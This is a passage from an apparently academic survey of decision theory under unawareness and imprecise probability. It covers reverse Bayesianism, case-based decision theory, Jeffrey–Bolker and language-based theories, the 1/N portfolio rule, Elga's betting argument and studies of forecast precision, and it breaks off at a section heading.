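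In the first case, you are staying in a flat that Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord. You hear someone singing in the shower and think it is equally likely to be Bob or the landlord. Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant. In the second case, someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. Then you learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. The new probabilities below are illustrative.

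| Case | Before | A sensible revision | What stays equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singer | landlord 0.5, Bob 0.5 | landlord 0.4, Bob 0.4, other tenant 0.2 | landlord and Bob |
| Coin | heads 0.5, lion 0.5 | heads 0.5, lion 0.4, Stonehenge 0.1 | heads and tails |

Without a restriction, the rule gives the new possibility no probability in either case. "Bob" and "a tenant" both began at 0.5, so they must stay equal, which leaves no probability for another tenant. With Steele and Stefánsson's restriction, the rule gives the right result for the singer but requires heads and lion to stay equally probable. If Stonehenge has any probability, tails then becomes more likely than heads merely because some coins have a different picture on the back.

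A defender might suggest that the new possibility enters with probability zero and gets a positive probability in a second step. Mahtani answers that this second step could not be Bayesian updating, which never raises a probability of zero. *Awareness revision and belief extension* (Roussos 2024) offers a better defence by separating the change in the list of possibilities from the change in the probabilities. Mahtani's cases then show that we need an account of how the list changes before we can state a rule like reverse Bayesianism. We could say that the coin case divides "tails" in two, while the singer case adds a person, and the ratio rule gives the right answer to each under that description. But we know which description to use because we know about coins and flats, so getting the right answer depends largely on knowledge we need before we can apply the rule.

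Another explanation, from Mahtani, is that you may have had an attitude to the possibility of another tenant before you consciously considered it. Hearing about another tenant will hardly surprise you if this is your first visit and the place looks like communal housing, but it will astonish you if you have stayed there many times and the two men tell you everything. On one version of this view, you had a probability for the other tenant all along, and ordinary Bayesian updating explains how your opinions change when new evidence, such as the tone of the singing, brings the possibility to mind. De Canson's *The Nature of Awareness Growth* also defends orthodox Bayesianism, by treating every discovery as an increase in a person's ability to tell possibilities apart.

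These views fit the tenant example better than the Newton example, because Newton plausibly had no disposition to bet on how speeds near that of light combine. They also make the earlier probability hard to measure, because offering you a bet on another tenant would make you aware of him.

Steele and Stefánsson are more sceptical. They think a person who becomes aware of something replaces her whole set of possibilities and may come to understand the old propositions differently, so no clear line separates the beliefs that the discovery affects from the rest. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, replace the strict ratio rule with a weaker condition: a person's present probability should equal the average of the probabilities she expects to have after thinking further. If she now assigns a French film a probability of 0.5 and thinks there is an even chance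 that reflection will raise this to 0.6, she must expect an average of 0.4 if it does not. The condition rules out a predictable drift in one direction, but it does not specify how to respond to a discovery she did not anticipate.

### When someone else reveals the new state

People often learn of a new possibility from somebody who gains by telling them. Francetich and Schipper (2025), in *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure Under Unawareness*, study a buyer, such as an economics professor who wants to remodel her house, who is unaware of some of the costs a contractor might have. The contractor knows his own cost and every cost he might have had. Before she offers him a menu of quantities and payments, he can tell her about costs she has not considered.

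If the contractor tells her about those costs, she learns that they are possible and that he wanted her to know. Francetich and Schipper therefore apply the ratio rule only to the costs that she cannot rule out from his decision to speak. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she gave three possible costs, from low to high, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. He tells her of a fourth, still higher, and she gives it 0.2. The plain ratio rule reduces the first three to 0.4, 0.24 and 0.16. But if she works out that a contractor with the lowest cost would have kept quiet, she must rule that cost out, even though she had thought it the most likely. The probabilities of the other three then become 0.4, about 0.27 and about 0.33, so the second and third costs keep their ratio of 3 to 2.

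Which contractors speak up depends on which costs the client has overlooked. If she is unaware only of high costs, every high-cost contractor will tell her about them, since otherwise her menu will contain no contract he can accept. If there are three possible costs and she has overlooked the highest, contractors with either of the lower costs also want her to know about it, because they look better by comparison and earn more. She therefore can't rule out any of the three costs when a contractor tells her. With more than three possible costs, some lower-cost contractors may prefer to stay silent, since she might focus on the high-cost contractors and design no contract that suits the lower-cost ones.

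If she has overlooked only low costs, no contractor tells her about them. News of cheaper contractors would make all the others look worse, and the cheapest can make more money from the menu she already has in mind. She cannot become suspicious of a contractor's silence, because she does not know he has anything to tell her.

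## Choosing without a list of states

The theories of discovery give a person a longer list of states when her old one turns out to be incomplete. Other theorists have tried to describe her choice without a list, and each has had to start from something else.

### Learning from past cases

A finance minister must decide this weekend whether to rescue a failing bank. She cannot say everything that might follow, but she remembers some earlier bank failures. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1995), in *Case-Based Decision Theory*, proposed that people in her position choose what has worked in similar cases. A case consists of a problem, the act somebody chose, and the result. If p is her present problem, she scores an act a by

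U(a) = the sum, over remembered cases in which someone chose a, of s(p, q) × [u(r) − H]

where q is the past problem and r its result. The similarity s(p, q) is a number between 0 and 1, u is utility, and H is her aspiration level, the utility she regards as good enough. An act that nobody has tried has no cases, so it scores zero.

Suppose the minister remembers three cases.

| Case | What the government did | Similarity | Utility of the result |
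|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rescued the bank | 0.8 | 5 |
| 2 | rescued the bank | 0.3 | −4 |
| 3 | let the bank fail | 0.5 | 4 |

She could also force the bank to merge with a rival, but she remembers no case where this was done. With an aspiration level of 0, a rescue scores 0.8 × 5 + 0.3 × (−4) = 2.8. The next table gives the scores of her options at three aspiration levels.

| Aspiration level | Rescue | Let it fail | Merger | Choice |
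|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 0 | rescue |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | let it fail |
| 5 | −2.7 | −0.5 | 0 | merger |

In expected utility theory the zero of the utility scale is arbitrary, but here it is the aspiration level, and moving it can change the choice. A minister with a low aspiration level repeats something familiar, while one whose past results have all fallen short of her aspiration level tries something new.

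The sum also favours acts with a longer record. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's second version, the similarities for each act add up to one. With an aspiration level of 0, a rescue then scores about 2.5 and letting the bank fail scores 4, so the minister lets it fail instead.

Instead of a list of states, the minister needs a memory, a utility for each result, an aspiration level and a set of similarity numbers. Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the similarities from preferences, much as Savage derived probabilities. Suppose her aspiration level is 0 and we know the first two similarities but not the third. We ask her how good the result of case 3 would have to be to make her indifferent between rescuing the bank and letting it fail. If the answer is a utility of 5.6, the third similarity is 2.8/5.6 = 0.5. The result we ask about never happened, so measuring the similarities requires hypothetical reasoning,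 even though the minister can use them without it.

The derivation doesn't determine what the similarities should be. Anyone who thinks she has no basis for a probability of 0.8 can also ask what basis she has for a similarity of 0.8. Multiplying all her similarities by the same positive number also leaves the ranking unchanged. If she thought the three cases were only a tenth as relevant, the scores would shrink but she would still choose the rescue. The ranking therefore cannot reflect a suspicion that this crisis is unlike any before.

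Similarity judgements can also keep a person from learning. According to *Perception of probabilities in situations of risk* (2010), someone who judges a stated probability by recalling similar situations may overvalue low probabilities and undervalue high ones. She will learn the true values if, as her memory grows, she becomes stricter about what counts as similar. If her standard stays the same, the errors persist however much she remembers.

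In *Act Similarity in CBDT*, Gilboa and Schmeidler criticize their own treatment of untried acts. That treatment implies that a woman is as likely to buy a house in a neighbourhood she does not know as in one she knows, because both houses are new to her and so score zero. They therefore consider similarity between acts as well as between problems, so that the minister could judge a merger partly by past rescues.

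Gilboa and Schmeidler (1996) prove in *Case-Based Optimization* that a person like this can learn to maximize expected utility. She faces the same options again and again, like a gambler at a row of slot machines, and does not know the odds. Over time she moves her aspiration level towards the best average result that any option has given her. Occasionally, but less and less often, she sets it a fixed amount above that average. With probability one, she ends up choosing the best options in nearly every round. If she never set her aspiration level above that average, she might stay with a poor option forever. If it started very high and she never lowered it, she would keep choosing almost at random.

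This gambler needs no prior, so she cannot start with one that rules out the truth. But the proof covers only a problem that repeats. Gilboa and Schmeidler note that expected utility theory is also most plausible for such problems, because frequencies can supply the probabilities. *Large Worlds* (2017), a chapter on models of learning, adds that reinforcement learning, in which people repeat what has worked, still assumes that they know the possible acts and outcomes.

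### Propositions in place of states

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey published a different theory in 1965, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied its representation theorem. In the Jeffrey–Bolker theory, a person has preferences among propositions, such as "it will rain" or "I break the egg into the bowl". Every proposition except a contradiction has a probability P and a desirability D. If A and B cannot both be true, then

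D(A or B) = [P(A)·D(A) + P(B)·D(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

An act is a proposition that the person can make true. Its desirability is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities *given the act*. Titelbaum, in *Decision Theory*, says the theory improves on Savage's by applying even when the states depend on the act. Suppose a student will pass an exam with probability 0.9 if she studies and 0.4 if she does not. Passing is worth 10 and studying subtracts 2. Studying has a desirability of 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−2) = 7, and not studying has 4. In a table with "pass" and "fail" as its states, not studying would look better in both columns (10 against 8, and 0 against −2).

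The theory also doesn't require people to rank Savage's impossible acts, such as one that yields a six-egg omelette even when the sixth egg is rotten. The cook ranks only propositions she considers possible, and she needs no constant acts, because the theory assigns desirability directly to propositions.

Preferences among propositions can still reveal probabilities. Suppose A and B each have a desirability of 0, C has a desirability of 10, and no two of them can be true together. If P(A) = 0.2, P(B) = 0.3 and P(C) = 0.2, then "A or C" has a desirability of (0.2 × 10)/(0.2 + 0.2) = 5, and "B or C" has a desirability of (0.2 × 10)/(0.3 + 0.2) = 4. The agent prefers "A or C" because A is less likely than B, so C is more likely to be true given "A or C" than given "B or C". If she liked the two equally, A and B would be equally probable.

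However, Bolker's theorem assumes that she can rank any two propositions in the algebra, the collection of propositions that the theory covers. It also assumes that each of these propositions divides into more specific ones without end. If she can wonder whether all cydophines are abordites, she needs a probability that they are. She even needs a probability for "I throw the egg away" while she is still deciding. Jeffrey and Bolker removed the list of states and the strange acts, but they still required a probability for every proposition in the algebra.

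The preferences may not even determine the probabilities. Suppose rain has a desirability of −1 and dry weather 1, each with probability 0.5, and nothing has a desirability below −4. Multiplying the probability of every proposition X by 1 + 0.2·D(X), where D(X) is its desirability, and dividing its desirability by the same factor lowers the probability of rain to 0.4 but leaves the ranking of propositions unchanged. Theorists can make the probabilities unique by assuming that desirability has neither an upper nor a lower limit, or by asking the person directly which propositions she thinks are more likely. With or without such a step, each set of numbers that fits her preferences gives every proposition in the algebra a precise probability.

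### States built out of words

Blume, Easley and Halpern (2009), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, begin with instructions that a person builds from basic acts, such as "buy 100 shares of IBM", and tests, which are yes-or-no questions about the world. These instructions can take the form "if t then a else b", where t is a test and a and b are basic acts or other instructions. The cook could use two tests, whether the egg floats and whether the date on the carton has passed, to form the instruction "if the egg floats, throw it away; otherwise, if the date has passed, use the saucer; otherwise, use the bowl".

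With n tests there are 2ⁿ combinations of answers, so the cook's two tests give four. Assigning one of the three basic acts to each combination gives 3⁴ = 81 different instructions, and she could follow any of them. If we treated the four combinations as Savage's states and kept the six consequences in the omelette table, there would be 6⁴ = 1,296 acts.

The main axiom, cancellation, compares two lists of instructions. Suppose that, whatever the answers to the tests, both lists lead to the same basic acts, the same number of times each. Then the person cannot like every instruction in the first list at least as much as its counterpart in the second, and like one of them more. For example, take these two lists:

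- "Throw it away if it floats, otherwise use the bowl", and "use the bowl if it floats, otherwise throw it away".
- "Use the bowl", and "throw it away".

Whether or not the egg floats, each list puts it in the bowl once and in the bin once. So a cook who prefers the first instruction in the first list to always using the bowl must like always throwing the egg away at least as much as the perverse instruction to use the bowl only if the egg floats.

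Blume and colleagues prove that if a person's preferences among instructions are complete and satisfy cancellation, she acts as if she were maximizing expected utility, with the combinations of answers as her states. The theorem also constructs the consequences, which makes it hard to separate her beliefs from her tastes. Blume and colleagues accept that the separation makes sense only if something outside their theory justifies those consequences.

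They also prove a version that doesn't assume completeness, which represents her with several probability distributions or several utility functions. This version may need more states than her tests provide, because she can be unsure of her preferences as well as of the answers to her tests. She also doesn't need preferences over every instruction the language allows, only over those in some chosen collection, such as the ones on offer.

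Even complete preferences may constrain probabilities only loosely here. Suppose she prefers a to b, and prefers "if t then a else b" to "if t then b else a". Any probability for t above 1/2 fits. This theory therefore comes closer than Jeffrey and Bolker's to dropping the demand for exact probabilities. She needs a vocabulary instead, and has no test for anything she has no word for.

The vocabulary can explain choices that otherwise look inconsistent. In an experiment that McNeil and colleagues published in 1982, people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. The share choosing radiation was 18% when the results were stated as the number of patients who would survive, and 44% when the same results were stated as the number who would die. Blume and colleagues treat "90 of 100 live" and "10 of 100 die" as separate tests. People who don't recognize that these are equivalent can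 satisfy the axioms and still answer the two questions differently.

A basic act can be vague. In *Language-based Decisions*, Bjorndahl and Halpern (2021) consider a policy maker deciding whether to raise the minimum wage to $15. The description leaves open whether businesses will close or automate. In their theorem, she chooses as if she filled in the missing details by imagining a world as close as possible to the present one, apart from the new wage. Her preferences determine what counts as close. *Coarse Descriptions and Cautious Preferences* (2024) gives axioms for a more pessimistic person, who ranks each description by the worst outcome that fits it.

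Two people may also have different vocabularies. Blume and colleagues point out that an investor who studies price–earnings ratios can trade shares with one who studies astrological tables without the two sharing a list of states. This leaves open whether they can tell each other what they believe.

Guerdjikova, Piermont and Quiggin (2026) answer with a theory of translation in *Do You Know What I Mean?*, first posted in 2025. For example, one person might describe the price of oil in steps of 10 dollars, and another in steps of 100 yuan, worth 15 dollars. If the second says the price will be between 500 and 700 yuan, or 75 to 105 dollars, the first cannot express this exactly. The inner translation, "between 80 and 100 dollars", is the broadest statement in the first person's language that implies the original. The outer translation, "between 70 and 110 dollars", is the narrowest statement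 in that language that the original implies.

If she assigns these two statements probabilities of 0.3 and 0.5, the statement in yuan has a probability between 0.3 and 0.5 for her. She ends up with an interval because her words do not match his, even though she has a precise probability for everything she can say.

Guerdjikova and colleagues prove that, for languages rich enough to have such best approximations, a single list of states can underlie both languages exactly when the translations meet three conditions. The translations in the two directions must fit together, the inner translation must imply the outer one, and the translations must preserve negation as far as both people's awareness allows. The shared list may contain distinctions that neither person can express alone.

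Suppose he knows that oil prices can fall below zero, as they briefly did early in the Covid pandemic, but this has never occurred to her. Then his "below 200 yuan" has no outer translation, because nothing she can say is broad enough to include a negative price. She therefore has no upper limit for the probability of his "below 200 yuan".

### Good enough, and safe enough

The American social scientist Herbert Simon thought that people often set a standard, look for options, and take the first one that meets it, rather than trying to find the best. He called this satisficing. Someone selling a house, for instance, can decide on an acceptable price and take the first offer that reaches it, without assigning a probability to any future offer. The aspiration level in case-based theory comes from this idea.

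The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that such shortcuts are often better than calculation when the world is large. Brighton and Gigerenzer (2012), in *Are rational actor models "rational" outside small worlds?*, contrast a maker of soup tins with a maker of flight control systems. Geometry can establish which tin holds 12 ounces of soup with the least metal. An aircraft's operating conditions are too complex and uncertain for a similar proof, and Brighton and Gigerenzer doubt that "optimal" is a useful word for flight control systems.

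Planners facing decades of uncertainty often compare plans across many scenarios without saying how likely each scenario is. One common measure is regret, which Savage introduced in 1951. A plan's regret in a scenario is how much worse it does than the best plan for that scenario. Suppose a coastal town must choose a sea wall. The invented costs below are in millions of dollars and include construction and flood damage.

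| Plan | Small rise in sea level | Medium rise | Large rise | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wall | 0 | 60 | 200 | 130 |
| Low wall | 20 | 20 | 120 | 50 |
| High wall | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

If the rise is large, the low wall costs 120 and the best plan costs 70, so the low wall's regret is 50. This is its largest regret, and every other plan has a larger one, so this rule selects the low wall. The maxmin rule would select the high wall, because its worst cost, 70, is the lowest of any plan.

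A plan's regret depends on which other plans are being considered. Suppose the town could also build a floating barrier that costs 100 after a small or medium rise but only 30 after a large one. The low wall's largest regret increases to 90, the high wall's stays at 70, and the barrier's is 100. The town should now build the high wall, even though it will not build the barrier. The scenarios also play much the same role as states. The planner does not have to give them probabilities or claim that they are complete, but she can compare plans only in scenarios that someone has described.

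### Equal shares

Harry Markowitz won a Nobel prize for showing how to choose investments by balancing average return against risk. *Randomized Signature Methods in Optimal Portfolio Selection* (2023) quotes an interview in which he recalled how he invested as a young man. He expected to feel stupid if the stock market soared without him or crashed while he was in it, so he "went 50–50." With n investments, the same rule puts 1/n of the money in each.

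DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, tested this rule against 14 optimizing models on seven datasets. The models were Markowitz's standard one and 13 extensions, most of them designed to reduce the damage from estimation errors. DeMiguel and colleagues used past returns to choose a portfolio with each model, then measured the portfolio's later return relative to risk, the safe return an investor would accept in its place, and the amount of trading it required. None of the 14 models was consistently better than equal shares on any of these measures.

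For 25 assets, the standard optimizing model requires estimates of 25 average returns, 25 variances and 300 covariances, which measure how pairs of assets move together. For 50 assets, the total rises from 350 estimates to 1,325, while equal shares require none. Using figures typical of the US stock market, DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that the standard model and its extensions would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat equal shares with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50. Investors commonly use five or ten years of data.

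*The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (2026) reports earlier findings that, for a moderately risk-averse investor, errors in estimated average returns do roughly ten times as much harm as comparable errors in the variances. It also describes a 2003 proof by Jagannathan and Ma that forbidding negative holdings has the same effect as shrinking some of the estimated covariances. An investor can therefore do better by imposing a restriction that would be a mistake if she knew the true figures.

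Gigerenzer has popularized the story of the 500 years, but Collins, in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, calls the academic record "messier". Many of the assets in the study were portfolios of stocks. According to Hedge Fund Alpha, an investment site, DeMiguel and colleagues acknowledged that this helps equal shares, because such assets already spread their risks and an investor loses less by not optimizing. The site also reports a 2012 argument by Kirby and Ostdiek that the results depend on how much the assets in a dataset differ in average return and variance. With better statistical models of changing volatility, optimized portfolios have often beaten equal shares on several datasets. The study is good evidence that a simple rule can match sophisticated ones when data are scarce, but it does not show that equal shares are best in general.

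The rule also depends on how somebody else has divided up the options. If a pension plan offers two stock funds and one bond fund, a worker who follows the rule will put two thirds of her savings in stocks. If the plan adds two more bond funds, she will put two fifths in stocks, though she has learned nothing about stocks or bonds. The probability that all cydophines are abordites also changed when we divided up the question differently.

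A Bayesian can reply that facts about the market explain why equal shares succeed. The rule does well when the assets are alike and the data are too few to tell them apart. *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* derives equal shares from symmetric beliefs, under which an investor has no reason to favour one asset over another. An investor with those beliefs would choose equal shares by maximizing expected utility, and would depart from them as evidence accumulated. On this view, DeMiguel and colleagues showed that investors should not trust noisy estimates, which Bayesians already believed.

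Some of the 14 models were Bayesian, and they did not consistently beat equal shares either. A defender can say that they had the wrong priors for these markets. That may be true, but it would have helped an investor only if she had known it beforehand. The same facts about the markets can explain why equal shares worked for an investor who never considered those facts, so the explanation does not show that she had a prior. But the rule's past success is a reason to use it in a new market only if that market resembles the old ones. An investor could express her judgement of that resemblance as a probability or, like the minister with her three banks, as a degree of similarity.

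## Does refusing a single probability make choices worse?

A woman who will neither buy a ticket that pays $1 if it rains for 40 cents nor sell one for 60 cents is safe from a Dutch book. But if she had done both, she would have made 20 cents whatever the weather. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) used cases like this to argue that a perfectly rational person always has precise probabilities.

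### Elga's two bets

A bookmaker offers someone two bets on rain tomorrow, one right after the other. She knows in advance that both are coming, her opinion about the rain won't change in between, and she values each extra dollar equally. Suppose she gives rain a range of probabilities, from 0.1 to 0.8.

| | Rain | No rain | Expected gain if P(rain) = 0.1 | Expected gain if P(rain) = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
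| Bet A | −$10 | +$15 | +$12.50 | −$5 |
| Bet B | +$15 | −$10 | −$7.50 | +$10 |
| Both | +$5 | +$5 | +$5 | +$5 |

Someone with a single probability takes bet A if that probability is below 0.6 and bet B if it is above 0.4, so she always takes at least one. The person with the range finds each bet good at one end of the range and bad at the other. Bewley's rule allows her to refuse both. Under the maxmin rule, she refuses both if she considers each bet by itself, because each has a negative expected gain in the worst case. She then gets nothing, when taking both would have given her $5 for certain.

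Elga thinks no perfectly rational person would do this, but admits he has no further argument for that premise. The philosopher Isaac Levi had already taken the opposite view, that a person has no obligation to use the same probability for two separate decisions. Most people will probably side with Elga, since the person choosing could foresee the $5.

So defenders of imprecise probabilities need a rule that forbids refusing both bets. One such rule is to act on the midpoint of the range, 0.45, which leads her to take both. But then she would value a ticket that pays $100 if it rains at exactly $45, and it is hard to see how evidence too poor to support an exact probability could support an exact price.

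Another candidate rule lets her choices change her opinions. When she refuses bet A, her range narrows to 0.6–0.8, and she then takes bet B. Elga objects that, by the same rule, someone who puts on a rain poncho would become confident of rain, although her choice of coat is no evidence about the weather.

Sally could also keep her opinions as they are, resolve to take bet B when she refuses bet A, and then follow through. Elga objects by comparing two situations in which Sally, who cares only about money, must decide about bet B. In one, she has refused bet A. In the other, nobody ever offered it to her. Bet B has the same payoffs in both situations, and her opinion about rain is the same, yet under the plan she may not refuse bet B in the first situation but may in the second. Elga makes the same objection to the idea that each refusal is rational by itself but refusing both bets is not.

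This is a good objection to a plan she makes after refusing bet A, because by then she can no longer guarantee herself $5 and bet B is an ordinary gamble. It is weaker against someone who looks ahead before the first bet. Suppose she uses the maxmin rule and has taken bet A. Holding it alone could mean an expected loss of $5, while adding bet B guarantees a gain of $5, so she will add it. If she refuses bet A, she will also refuse bet B and get nothing. She foresees this, so she takes bet A. She treats Sally's two situations alike and still gets the $5. *Unsharp sharpness*, by Sahlin and Weirich, also defends the maxmin rule against Elga, and *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, by Bradley and Steele (2014), argues more generally that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions.

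Looking ahead does not help someone who follows Bewley's rule and treats whatever she holds as the status quo. Once she has taken bet A, adding bet B is not an improvement under every prior, so she will not add it. To end up with both bets, she has to decide at the start to take them and then keep to that plan. Elga objects to a bare rule against breaking plans, comparing it to a rule against breaking mirrors. But the bettor cannot rank holding bet A alone against the certain $5 that the two bets pay together, so keeping to the plan never requires her to do something she considers worse.

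Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, argues that Elga's argument fails if an imprecise probability is a kind of vagueness, like the vagueness of "tall". On one version of this view, a claim about what a person should do is true if it holds for every exact probability in her range. "She should take at least one bet" is then true, although neither "she should take bet A" nor "she should take bet B" is. If she refuses both, at least one refusal was a mistake, but there is no fact about which. This explains what is wrong with refusing both, but gives her little help in deciding whether to take bet B after she has refused bet A.

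### Changed plans and unwanted information

The maxmin chooser escapes Elga's bets by predicting her own later choices, but in other problems she will dislike the choices she predicts. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that if we accept the usual choices in Ellsberg's problem as rational, we must also accept caring about irrelevant sunk costs or avoiding information as rational. They expect most economists to find such behaviour absurd.

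Ellsberg's urn, with its 10 red balls and 20 that are black or white, shows how this can happen. Suppose a woman names either red or black, and wins $100 if the ball drawn is white or the colour she named. She can name the colour before the draw, or wait until the experimenter has told her whether the ball is white.

Naming black now amounts to betting on black or white, and naming red amounts to betting on red or white. The first bet ranks higher under the maxmin rule, so she should name black.

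Now suppose she waits and hears that the ball is not white. She updates each of her priors by Bayes' rule.

| Black balls in the urn | Chance of red, given "not white" | Chance of black, given "not white" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 20 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Red now has a chance of at least 1/3, while black's chance could be zero, so she names red, reversing her plan. Her answer matters only when the ball isn't white, and she would reverse her plan in every such case.

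If she foresees the reversal, she will not want to wait, because waiting amounts to betting on red or white, which she values at 1/3, while she values naming black now at 2/3. If each dollar is worth the same to her, she would pay up to about $33 to avoid hearing free and accurate news. Narrowing her set of priors reduces the problem but does not remove it. If she considers only compositions in which black has a probability between 1/4 and 5/12, she still switches to red after the news and would pay about $8 not to hear it.

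Someone with a single probability never has this trouble. She names black if she thinks it more likely than red, and hearing "not white" does not change which is more likely. Free news cannot make her worse off by her own estimate, because she can always ignore it.

Siniscalchi replies in *Two out of three ain't bad* that the behaviour only seems unreasonable and results from basic trade-offs that arise naturally when people face ambiguity. In the urn example, the woman wants to avoid the choice she would make after hearing the news. She would gladly hear it if she could first commit to black.

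She could also keep to black after hearing "not white" because she would have won $100 on white. She would then have no reason to avoid the news, but her choice between red and black would depend on a prize she can no longer win. This resembles the concern with sunk costs that Al-Najjar and Weinstein object to. A third option is to follow Bewley's rule, under which she cannot rank red and black before or after the news. She can then treat her original plan as the status quo and has no reason to turn the news down.

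Every way of avoiding the problem therefore has some drawback. Gilboa and colleagues do not put consistency above every other demand, so they could accept such a drawback where no evidence supports a probability. We cannot tell from the urn example how often people would face one. The woman knows exactly what news may come and how she will respond, which is less common outside a laboratory.

### A contest between simulated bettors

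Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis, in *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, describe a study of how people who refuse a single probability do in an ordinary problem not designed to trap them. They programmed players to bet on a coin of unknown bias. In each game, a player sees four tosses and can then bet on the fifth, at odds set by a random price δ between 0 and 1. A bet on heads wins 1 − δ or loses δ, a bet on tails wins δ or loses 1 − δ, and a player who abstains gets nothing. A test consists of 1,000 games with the same coin, and players remember every toss. The coin's chance of heads was 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9.

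One player, called Stan, has a single prior on which every bias is equally likely. Stan's probability of heads after n tosses, h of them heads, is

(h + 1) / (n + 2)

The other players have a set of priors, some biased towards heads and some towards tails, and use one of nine decision rules. In a follow-up study, Radzvilas, Peden and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison of imprecise Bayesianism and Dempster–Shafer theory for automated decisions*, give the range of such a player's probabilities for heads as

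from (h + 1) / (n + 100) to (h + 99) / (n + 100)

Stan made the highest average profit overall, with the clearest lead when the coin was strongly biased. With other coins, some imprecise players matched Stan, but none did better. Stan was also less likely than any imprecise player to be losing money overall. This is surprising because people often defend imprecise probabilities as the cautious choice. Cautious players missed early winnings that would have covered their later losses.

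The follow-up study ran 1,000 tests for each coin and counted the players' decisions. The next table gives the averages per 1,000 games for the coin with a 0.9 chance of heads. The "optimist" weights a bet's best expected payoff by 3/4 and its worst by 1/4. Of the imprecise players in that study, the optimist earned the most and the maxmin player the least.

| Player | Bets on heads | Bets on tails | Abstains |
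|---|---|---|---|
| Stan | 899 | 101 | 0 |
| Optimist | 869 | 131 | 0 |
| Maxmin | 830 | 93 | 77 |

If the prices are evenly spread, a player who knew the bias would bet on heads about 900 times, so Stan's record is almost perfect. The others go wrong mainly in the early games. *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance* (Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which this coin has landed heads eight times in nine tosses and the price is 0.7. Stan's probability of heads is 9/11, or about 0.82, so Stan bets on heads, which has a true expected gain of 0.2. The imprecise players' probabilities of heads still range from 0.08 to 0.98. The optimist bets on tails, which has a true expected loss of 0.2, and a maxmin player abstains.

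All the players faced the same tosses and the same prices, so luck does not explain the difference. But the comparison did not hold the speed of learning fixed. Stan's prior counts as much as two earlier tosses, while each prior in the formula for the imprecise players counts as much as 100. A player with a single prior equivalent to 50 heads and 50 tails would put the probability of heads at 58/109, or about 0.53, after the same nine tosses, and would also bet on tails. A player with a set of priors can learn quickly if each prior counts for less. If the range starts at 1/3 to 2/3 and each prior counts as only three tosses, the range moves to 0.75–0.83 after those nine tosses, and the optimist bets on heads.

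Peden and colleagues agree that narrower sets would do better, but argue that the narrower sets represent the players' initial ignorance less well. They call this trade-off the ambiguity dilemma. A player whose set contains every prior learns nothing, and still has a range from 0 to 1 after seeing a hundred heads in a row. Radzvilas and colleagues also accept that many single priors would do worse than the imprecise players. Their results are good evidence that a wide set of priors that change slowly with evidence leads to worse choices when even small samples are informative, but weaker evidence for single probabilities in general.

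In the follow-up study, Radzvilas and colleagues kept the initial range and the decision rules fixed and changed only how the players learned. Half the players used Dempster–Shafer theory, which has its own rule for combining pieces of evidence. After 24 heads in 25 tosses, their range for the probability of heads was 0.21–0.98, compared with 0.20–0.98 for the ordinary imprecise players, and the two groups performed almost identically.

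Peden and colleagues tried a more drastic remedy, in which players discard any prior that made the evidence less than 75% as probable as the best prior did. Combined with the optimist's rule, this did not improve profits either. It can also produce contradictory ranges. After the eight heads in nine tosses, the lowest probability is about 0.74 for heads and 0.69 for tails. A player who bought tickets at both prices would lose money however the coin landed, which is a Dutch book.

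### What forecasters lose by rounding

Real forecasters do not know that their problem resembles a coin toss. John Maynard Keynes wrote that for questions like the price of copper twenty years ahead, there is no scientific basis for any calculable probability. If he was also right about politics, the difference between a forecast of 60% and one of 70% should often be noise, and rounding forecasts should do no harm.

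In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tested this on 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015. The forecasts answered 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a certain date. They came from the Good Judgment Project, part of a series of forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency.

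The researchers measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared distance between the forecast and what happened, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it does not. They then divided the scale from 0 to 100% into a few steps, moved each forecast to the middle of its step, and scored it again. The table gives the average increase in error. Its first column uses the seven phrases, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain", that US intelligence analysts are supposed to use.

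| Forecasters | Seven official phrases | Seven equal steps | Three steps | Two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The superforecasters, the top 2% of performers in each year, lost by far the most. Their percentage losses are so large partly because their errors were so small to begin with. If someone forecasts 98% and the event happens, the squared error is 0.0004. Rounding that forecast to 75%, the upper of two steps, raises the squared error to 0.0625, more than 150 times as large. But the superforecasters also lost accuracy on forecasts near 50%, by an average of 1.8% with seven equal steps.

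These results count against the idea that numbers in such a field are meaningless. They also suggest that most people gain little from being more precise than seven well-chosen phrases allow. For forecasters as a whole, switching from those phrases to exact percentages improved the score by less than 1%.

However, the study does not compare single probabilities with sets of probabilities. A rounded forecast is still a single number, and forecasters in the tournament could not give a range and decline to bet within it. They were volunteers, and they made their predictions an average of 76 days before the question closed, a much shorter period than Keynes's twenty years.

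### Testing choices without a list

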